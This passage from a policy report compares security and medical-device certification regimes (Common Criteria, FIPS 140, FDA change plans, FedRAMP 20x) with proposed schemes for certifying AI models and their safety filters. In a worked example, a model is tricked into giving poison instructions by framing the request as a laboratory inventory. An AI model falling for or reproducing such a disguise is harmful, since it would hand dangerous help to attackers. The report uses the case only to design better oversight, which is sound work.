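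| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditor's qualifications and conduct | A state agency | On application; recognised verifiers also report yearly | None |
| New York RAISE Act | No required audit | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed), large developers | The company's compliance with its own framework | An auditor the company chooses | Yearly | None; a substantially modified model needs only the company's own report |
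| FRONTIER Act (proposed), very large developers | Whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate | A licensed verifier the company chooses | At least every six months | The verifier can report sooner if the risks change |

None of these rules ties approval to one exact version. The EU AI Act comes closest, because its assessment applies to a particular system and must be repeated after a large enough change. The American rules don't provide for certifying models, so there are no model certificates to become outdated. A hospital choosing between two models could read each developer's transparency report and the latest audit of each company, but would find no independent verdict on either model.

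### Proposals for graded assurance

Some proposals would give buyers more information by grading audit results. An intermediate version of SB 813 had two sets of standards, neither of which is in the final law. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the minimum standards covered whether a system complied with California law, and the advanced standards covered whether it went well beyond the law and reflected the best current practice.

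*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest involves continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

California's advanced standard would have graded how good the system was, while the Assurance Levels grade how far a reader can trust the auditor's conclusions. A thorough audit could find that a company has poor safeguards, which a brief one might miss. As with Common Criteria's EALs, buyers could easily mistake a number from one to four for a measure of safety, unless the certificate stated the auditor's findings next to it.

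Graded levels could also affect how quickly a verdict goes out of date. An auditor who works continuously can follow a model through its updates, but she needs permanent access to the company and ongoing pay. A short audit costs less but covers the company only as it was during the visit.

### How old an AI certificate would be

California's original plan raises the question of what would happen if certifying one model took as long as a Common Criteria certification. The table starts from OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and adds the estimates from GAO's laboratories and Schaffer, which are about six months for the documents, then four to six months for an EAL2 evaluation or one to two years for EAL4.

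| Evaluation | Certificate, if OpenAI began the documents at release | Certificate, if the documents were ready at release |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | June to August 2026 | December 2025 to February 2026 |
| EAL4 | February 2027 to February 2028 | August 2026 to August 2027 |

By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken GPT-5 on an index of AI capability that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Even the earliest certificate in the table would have arrived after a newer model had taken the lead. An EAL4 certificate with documents started at release would have arrived at least 15 months after Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5.

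A certificate that arrives after 12 months would be of little use to a buyer who always wants the most capable model, but many buyers do not insist on that. A bank that has built and tested its software around one model may keep it for years, and the certificate could still be useful for the rest of that time. A model also does not become less safe when it loses first place on an index.

The durations are only a rough guide, since they come from evaluations of firewalls and operating systems 20 years ago. Laboratories might test an AI model faster because they can automate many of the tests. They might also take longer, because nobody has written a Protection Profile for such a model and the parties would first have to agree on what to test. The calculation also assumes that GPT-5 stayed the same during the evaluation. If the certificate also covered the filters, each change to a filter during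 those months could have forced the laboratory to repeat some tests.

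## Choosing the rules of an AI certification scheme

A scheme's designer can write rules that let an AI product change without losing its certificate, but each such rule gives up some of the certainty the older regimes offered.

| Decision | Older regimes' choice | Alternative | Main cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate attaches to | One version in one configuration | A system that may change within agreed limits | Buyers know less exactly what the laboratory tested |
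| Which changes need review | Every change to the certified version | Only changes outside an approved plan | The developer makes the first judgement |
| Urgent fixes | No certificate for the fixed version until approval | Provisional cover while tests and review go on | Customers may rely on a faulty fix |
| Test methods | Orange Book: a frozen text with growing interpretations | A technical body revises the tests on set dates | Results from different years are harder to compare |
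| Deadlines | CMVP: a two-year limit that fell on the vendor | A limit that falls on the scheme | Spare staff, or some changes that nobody reviews in time |
| Expiry and records | Usually five years, with the analysis of changes unpublished | Shorter terms and a public log of changes | More testing, and some help to attackers |
| Measuring the effect | Little data on flaws found or missed | Repeated tests by separate laboratories | Money, and results that may embarrass the scheme |

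### What the certificate attaches to

Patel argues that when software changes weekly or daily, a months-long evaluation certifies a build that is long out of date by the time the certificate arrives. One expert told Ferreira and colleagues that companies may rebuild containers (packaged programs) every hour. Customers of a cloud service also cannot stay on the evaluated version once the vendor replaces it, because the vendor runs the only copy. Many AI models are offered as cloud services.

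Patel suggests two replacements for the fixed version, though he thinks neither is ready for a scheme to use. One is to certify the process that produces the builds and examine a sample of them. Sampling is cheap but can easily miss a bad build. Suppose a developer releases 50 builds a year, three of them have a serious weakness, and a laboratory examines five at random. The chance that it picks none of the three is:

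(47/50) × (46/49) × (45/48) × (44/47) × (43/46) ≈ 72 percent

Patel's other suggestion is to certify a small core that rarely changes and leave the rest free to change. FIPS 140 already does something similar for encryption. In an AI system the obvious core is the trained weights, but a certificate for the weights alone would not cover the filters and access rules around them, which do much to prevent misuse and probably change more often.

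Machine learning also makes it harder to write down what is being certified. An evaluator can test a router's cipher suites one by one, but a trained model has no such list of behaviors, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them beforehand. Patel finds it unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should state.

A scheme could certify a statistical claim, for instance that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks of a named type succeed. If a laboratory makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, it can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. This claim would therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a success, which is feasible if they are automated. The result holds only for attacks like those tested, and someone may soon invent a new kind, so the certificate would have to name the attacks tested and give the date.

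Buyers would still learn most from a certificate for the deployed system. To keep such a certificate current, the scheme has to let the system change within limits. US medical regulators have allowed this for some AI products since 2023.

### Approving medical AI changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that serves as a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumors in scans. A manufacturer normally has to submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. The plans are optional, and the agency issued its final guidance on them for AI devices on 4 December 2024. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains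 the rules.

A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications names each intended change. It also states whether the change will happen automatically, and whether it will reach every device or only some.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

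Before releasing a change, the manufacturer checks whether the plan includes it, and whether the new version was developed by the planned methods and reached the pass marks. If so, the manufacturer records and releases the change. If not, the change will probably need a new application.

The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make the system faster, as long as its accuracy stays above set levels. The manufacturer can release a version that is 20 percent faster and performs as well as the original, but not one for use with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't include dose changes.

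Other rules keep the plans narrow. The agency recommends limiting each plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. The impact assessment should also compare each modified version with the original device, because small losses could otherwise add up. If each update could be two percentage points less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by 20 points.

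The EU AI Act's exception for planned changes resembles these plans, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed a plan must be.

#### How many manufacturers use the plans

Few manufacturers have asked for a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 percent. If both studies used the same definition, only 15 devices in 2023 and 2025 combined would have had plans. That seems unlikely after the agency had finalized its guidance, so the two studies probably counted differently.

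Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) suggests a likely one. A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and makers of innovative AI often can't foresee them. The freedom a plan gives also depends on what the regulator will accept. One author works for Philips, a medical device maker, but the limit to foreseeable changes follows from the rules themselves. Some manufacturers may also have planned no significant changes.

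A general-purpose AI developer could plan for new filters, or for retraining on more examples of known attacks, but not for unexpected abilities.

#### One update made under a plan

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors recognize the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from CT scans, shows how large a planned change can be. Its first version used only the scan. The second adds another type of neural network and also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Its maker, IMVARIA, could introduce the second version without a new FDA application.

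*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra et al., 2026) compared the old and new versions of the system on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected 44.6 percent of those cases and correctly cleared 88.0 percent of the other patients, against 41.0 and 86.6 percent for the old one. The published rates imply that the new version was right about eight of the roughly ten patients on whom the two disagreed, but ten disagreements are too few to establish an improvement.

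The plan required evidence that the new version was less than ten percentage points worse on either measure, so a version that detected slightly fewer cases could still have passed. A designer who copies this method has to decide how much loss to tolerate, because a strict limit needs many more test cases and a loose one lets a worse product keep its approval.

The test used the same patients as the first version's validation, so the comparison is fair because neither version got easier cases. But a developer that tried many candidates on those patients could find one that passed by luck. People at IMVARIA helped write the study, and nobody outside the company needed to approve the result before release. A scheme for AI safeguards would do better to have a laboratory hold the test cases and replace some of them for each update.

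### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, deals with products that change all the time. Under its traditional process, a provider writes a long security plan, an outside assessor checks it, and an agency usually sponsors the application. In March 2025 the program announced a new approach, FedRAMP 20x, and began piloting it that year with low-risk services.

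Providers in the pilot needed no sponsor. They had to show that they met a set of "key security indicators", such as strong authentication for staff, and to support this with automated checks where possible. The checks produce machine-readable results, so a provider can repeat the checks after every change, whereas a written plan describes the service only as it was at the plan's last edit.

In 2025, FedRAMP also published rules that let providers make many changes by giving notice instead of getting advance approval. Routine maintenance needs no special notice. A provider can make an "adaptive" change, which adjusts the existing service, and report it afterwards. It must give notice before making a "transformative" change, which alters the service's risks more deeply, so that agencies have time to respond. A change that moves the service into a different risk category still needs a new assessment.

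These rules remove a queue but leave each agency to judge what a notice means for its own systems. A small agency may lack the staff to do that. The provider also decides which label fits.

Automated checks work best on facts a computer can read from a system's settings, such as whether strong authentication is on. An AI scheme could use them to confirm that a filter is running, that it is the approved version, and that nobody has excluded a group of users from it. The settings don't show whether the filter stops a determined attacker, so a laboratory would still have to test that by attacking it.

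### Fixing a weakness in a certified model's safeguards

Suppose a developer sells a certified AI model to hospitals as a cloud service. A researcher publishes a way to get the model to give instructions for making a poison by disguising the request as a laboratory inventory. The developer can stop this by changing a filter, without retraining the model.

The table shows the timeline of the fix under two rules. The dates are invented, but both columns use 30 days for the laboratory and 35 for the scheme, as in the example of the router's cryptographic module.

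| Day | Rule modelled on FIPS 140 revalidation | Rule with immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher publishes the weakness | The researcher publishes the weakness |
| 2 | The developer finishes a new filter | The developer finishes a new filter and runs the scheme's automated tests |
| 3 | The developer sends the filter to its laboratory; certified customers keep the old one | The filter passes, and every customer gets it; the public record marks the certificate "fix under review" |
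| 20 | The laboratory finds that the new filter blocks questions about treating poisoning | The laboratory finds the same fault |
| 21 | The developer corrects the filter | The developer corrects the filter, repeats the tests and releases it |
| 33 | The laboratory reports to the scheme | The laboratory reports to the scheme |
| 68 | The scheme approves the fix, and certified customers get it | The scheme confirms the fix and removes the mark |

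The review takes 65 days under either rule, but hospitals use different versions in the meantime. Under the FIPS-style rule, a hospital that insists on a certificate runs a model with a published weakness until day 68. With immediate release, it gets the new filter on day 3, but for 18 days that filter refuses some questions that doctors urgently need answered. The FIPS-style rule would have kept this fault from hospitals that insist on a certificate.

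The FIPS-style rule lets the developer release the filter on day 3 without a certificate. But unlike the router's vendor, the developer runs the service, so it must either move all its customers to an uncertified version or keep the old one running for those who need the certificate. While the old version runs, anyone with access to it can use the published trick, and the victims could be people with no connection to the hospital. An agency that leaves a router unpatched also puts others at some risk, but much of the damage would fall on the agency itself. The risk to outsiders from an unfixed AI service is the best reason to let developers release urgent fixes before they are evaluated.

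#### What the automated tests should include

The automated tests should include the published attack, variations on it, the attacks from the original evaluation, and a large set of harmless questions that the filter should let through. In the example, the harmless set evidently had too few questions about treating poisoning.

These tests would be less dependable than NIST's automated algorithm tests, because a program that has to judge whether thousands of model answers give dangerous help will make some mistakes. The laboratory should therefore read a sample of the answers during its review.

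A scheme can limit the damage from a bad fix by restricting the fast route to three kinds of change: tightening a filter, withdrawing a feature, and restoring an earlier approved version. Withdrawing a feature can hurt customers who depend on it, but it is unlikely to give an attacker anything new. If the laboratory later rejects the fix, the scheme should require a replacement within days and tell customers what went wrong.

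### Where the comparison with security products breaks down

#### Retraining can change other behavior

The example would be much harder to judge if the developer had retrained the model. An engineer can usually trace which of a router's functions a patch affects. Retraining changes numbers that the model uses for many tasks, so teaching it to refuse poison recipes might also make it worse at explaining drug doses, or easier to trick in another language.

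FIPS 140's route for fixing published vulnerabilities requires a laboratory to confirm that the vendor changed only what the fix needed. A laboratory could not confirm this for a retrained model by reading the changed weights, so it would have to repeat all the important tests, including those that seem unrelated to the vulnerability.

An average can also hide worse results for some groups. Fibresolve's second version correctly cleared more patients without the disease overall. Yet when Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues left out three groups of patients whose diagnoses are hard to separate, it cleared 88.0 percent of the rest, compared with 89.0 percent for the old version. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it shows why a scheme should look at results for separate groups of users and topics.

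Retrained models should therefore not qualify for the fast route. When only retraining can fix a weakness well, the developer could tighten a filter at once and send the retrained model through a longer review. Customers would face more wrongful refusals until the review ended.

#### Developers may call large changes small

A fast route for fixes gives the developer a reason to describe a major upgrade as a fix. FIPS 140's count of changed items is meant to prevent this. Counting changed weights would be of little use for AI, because changing a few could matter greatly and changing a great many could have hardly any effect.

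The scheme could classify updates by their measured effects. The laboratory would run a fixed set of tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards before and after each update, and any result that moved beyond a set limit would trigger a full review, whatever the developer had called the update. Test results would be harder to dispute than a developer's label, but they would miss any new ability that the tests did not measure.

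Random audits would add some protection. Suppose a developer saves $1 million by calling an upgrade a fix, the scheme audits one change in ten, and an audit exposes eight in ten false labels. The chance of being caught is then 8 percent, so the penalty has to exceed $12.5 million for cheating to lose money on average. Suspension from the fast route might work better than a fine because it takes away the route the developer abused, but it would also slow that developer's next real fix.

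#### A certified process can turn into paperwork

The more kinds of change a scheme permits, the more it depends on the developer's process. The easiest way to check a process is to read its written records. But this can lead developers to produce records just for the evaluators, as Orange Book vendors did when they hired people to write design documents that their own engineers did not use.

Change plans carry a similar risk. Dabek and colleagues found all four of the elements they looked for in the records of 72 percent of the FDA's authorized plans. The records for the other plans, about 12 of them, lacked at least one element. The FDA may have seen more than the researchers did, but outsiders can see only what is published.

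Ferreira and colleagues interviewed 18 experts to compare Common Criteria with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. The aviation interviewees were much more positive about the consistency of evaluators than the Common Criteria interviewees were. Aviation inspectors visit developers from an early stage, about three times a year on average according to one interviewee, and manufacturers cannot opt out of certification. However, the study also quotes a critic who called belief in such standards "superstition, not science or engineering."

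An AI scheme could avoid relying on paperwork alone by running unannounced tests of the live service. If a developer states in its documents that the service blocks a certain attack, a laboratory can open an ordinary customer account and try the attack. The developer would have to accept that some of the unusual requests it receives come from its certifiers.

### Revising the tests without changing the law

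A law that listed particular AI tests would have the same problem as the Orange Book, whose wording was frozen, and would probably have it sooner. Developers can also train a model on published tests, and a good score then means little.

The FDA's rules are easier to revise because the law only authorizes change plans, and the agency puts the details in guidance. A new edition of that guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), came out eight months after the first final one and did not need a vote in Congress. An AI law could similarly state which harms to test for and how independent the testers must be, and leave the methods to a technical body.

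That body could publish a numbered edition of the tests every six months, let evaluations finish under the edition they began with, and keep part of each edition secret. Tests for newly discovered dangerous attacks would have to apply at once, even to evaluations already under way. Secret tests are harder for a developer to challenge, so the scheme would need an appeals panel with access to them.

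Ferreira and colleagues argue that looser standards leave more room for new techniques but make it harder for evaluators to reach the same verdict. They also quote a Common Criteria developer who warned that if certification falls behind technology, "everyone's gonna get waivers and no one's gonna care". Aviation authorities keep their evaluators consistent with shared position papers, training and yearly workshops. An AI scheme that revised its tests twice a year would have to repeat this work twice as often.

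### Reviewers and deadlines

A scheme that reviews every change needs more staff than its average workload suggests. A standard formula gives the average time from submission to decision for one team that handles one change at a time, when changes arrive at random and vary in difficulty:

average time = 1 / (changes the team can review per month − changes submitted per month)

| Team's capacity per month | Changes submitted per month | Average time to a decision |
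|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 3 days |
| 50 | 48 | 15 days |
| 50 | 49 | 1 month |
| 50 | More than 50 | Grows without limit |

A real scheme would have several teams, but its waits would also climb steeply as it approached full capacity. The wait in the first row stays at three days because the team is idle a fifth of the time, though a finance ministry might see that time as waste.

The CMVP's two-year limit penalized vendors for a queue they did not control. A deadline for the scheme itself would be fairer, but missing it must have a consequence. If a developer tightens a filter, its provisional certificate could become a full one unless the scheme objects within 60 days. Developers could then plan around the date, and ministers would have an incentive to fund reviewers before an overloaded scheme let poor fixes through. Automatic approval would be reckless for a model with new dangerous abilities,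 because an understaffed office would approve it simply by missing the deadline.

Starting evaluation earlier can also shorten the wait. In aviation, evaluation runs alongside development, which takes three to five years, while Common Criteria vendors often arrive with a finished product and customers waiting. A laboratory evaluating an AI model could start writing its tests while the developer trains the model. But an evaluator who has advised a developer for months may find it harder to fail the model, so someone else should make the final decision.

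### Expiry and a public record of changes

FIPS 140 certificates last five years, which would probably be too long for AI safeguards because attackers keep finding new methods. A scheme could instead renew certificates every six months after testing the system against the latest attacks. A hospital that had built its software around one model might then lose its certified version at short notice, so the scheme should distinguish certificates that have expired from those withdrawn because of a known danger. The CMVP makes a similar distinction between historical and revoked modules. Hospitals could keep using a system for a set period after its certificate expired, but would have to stop quickly if the certificate was withdrawn.

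For each fix, an AI scheme should publish when the developer learned of the weakness, when it released the fix, how it classified the change, which tests the new version passed, and when the review ended. The older regimes' records mostly contain only approval dates, but an AI scheme could collect the rest from the start at little expense. It should withhold the details of an attack until all customers have the fix.

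Customers also have to hear about changes, and few people reread the instructions for a program they use every day. Eglovitch reports that among the FDA plans that included a way to notify users, 70 percent relied on changes to labels or instructions and only 30 percent on direct messages. Over half used at least two methods.

Patel would like certificates to include machine-readable information, such as the evaluated configuration and how thoroughly the laboratory tested each part. A hospital's software could then check each morning whether the model's certificate was full, provisional or withdrawn. He doubts that the format would be the hard part and asks whether purchasers would read the extra information, although an automatic warning would not depend on their reading it.

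### Measuring whether the scheme works

A scheme that counts only reported accidents will miss slow changes. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because it isn't a reportable event. An AI scheme should therefore repeat some tests on the live service every month and publish the trend. It has to keep those tests the same for a few years, even while it revises the others, because otherwise a change in the results could come from either the model or the test.

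Two laboratories that examine the same system separately can also estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The method assumes that a weakness found by one laboratory is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice both will probably find the easy ones and miss the hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is still more informative than a pass, and a laboratory that keeps finding far fewer weaknesses than its rivals would stand out.

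Neither method shows what would have happened without the scheme. There may be too few developers of the most capable models for a randomized trial to give a clear answer. The scheme could get a baseline by starting its monthly tests a year before it issues the first certificates, although safeguards might have improved over that year anyway. Repeat examinations roughly double the cost of testing, so the scheme would probably reserve them for a random sample.

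### Delaying a more capable model on purpose

There is a good case for requiring some delay before a developer releases a more capable model, although the discussion so far has treated delay as something to minimize. Some mistakes are permanent. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take back the copies. A waiting period gives laboratories time to look for dangerous abilities while the developer can still retrain the model, restrict access to it or cancel the release. If the model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the people who maintain widely used programs could also get it first and fix the flaws it finds.

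The waiting period is worthwhile if the harm the extra testing is likely to prevent outweighs the benefits people miss in the meantime. Those benefits can be large, for example if the model would speed up medical research. A rival outside the scheme might also release a similar model first, which would expose the public to the danger anyway and lose the careful developer customers.

The case for waiting is usually weaker for an urgent fix than for a new model. The weakness is already in a product that people use, and attackers may know about it, so each day of waiting prolongs an existing danger. Before a new model's release, customers still have the old model, and outsiders cannot yet misuse the new one. However, the case for waiting weakens if the developer already uses the new model widely inside the company, because the danger may begin before the release.

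A scheme that deliberately delays release should also ensure that testing takes place during the delay. The Intel network module in the CMVP's queue waited 250 days for a reviewer, and nobody examined it while it waited. An AI scheme could set a period of perhaps 60 days, list the tests that the laboratory must complete, and let the developer release the model on the last day unless the laboratory has found a specified danger. The scheme should book the laboratory's staff before the period begins. Otherwise the 60 days might pass with little testing, and the scheme would have to either allow the release of an unexamined model or extend the wait with no fixed end.

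Developers could undermine these rules by putting an urgent fix only in the new model. Customers would then have to wait for the fix while the new model is tested, and the scheme would be pressured to cut the tests short. The scheme should require developers to repair the old model separately for as long as customers depend on it. Developers would have to maintain two models at once, but customers would get the fix sooner.
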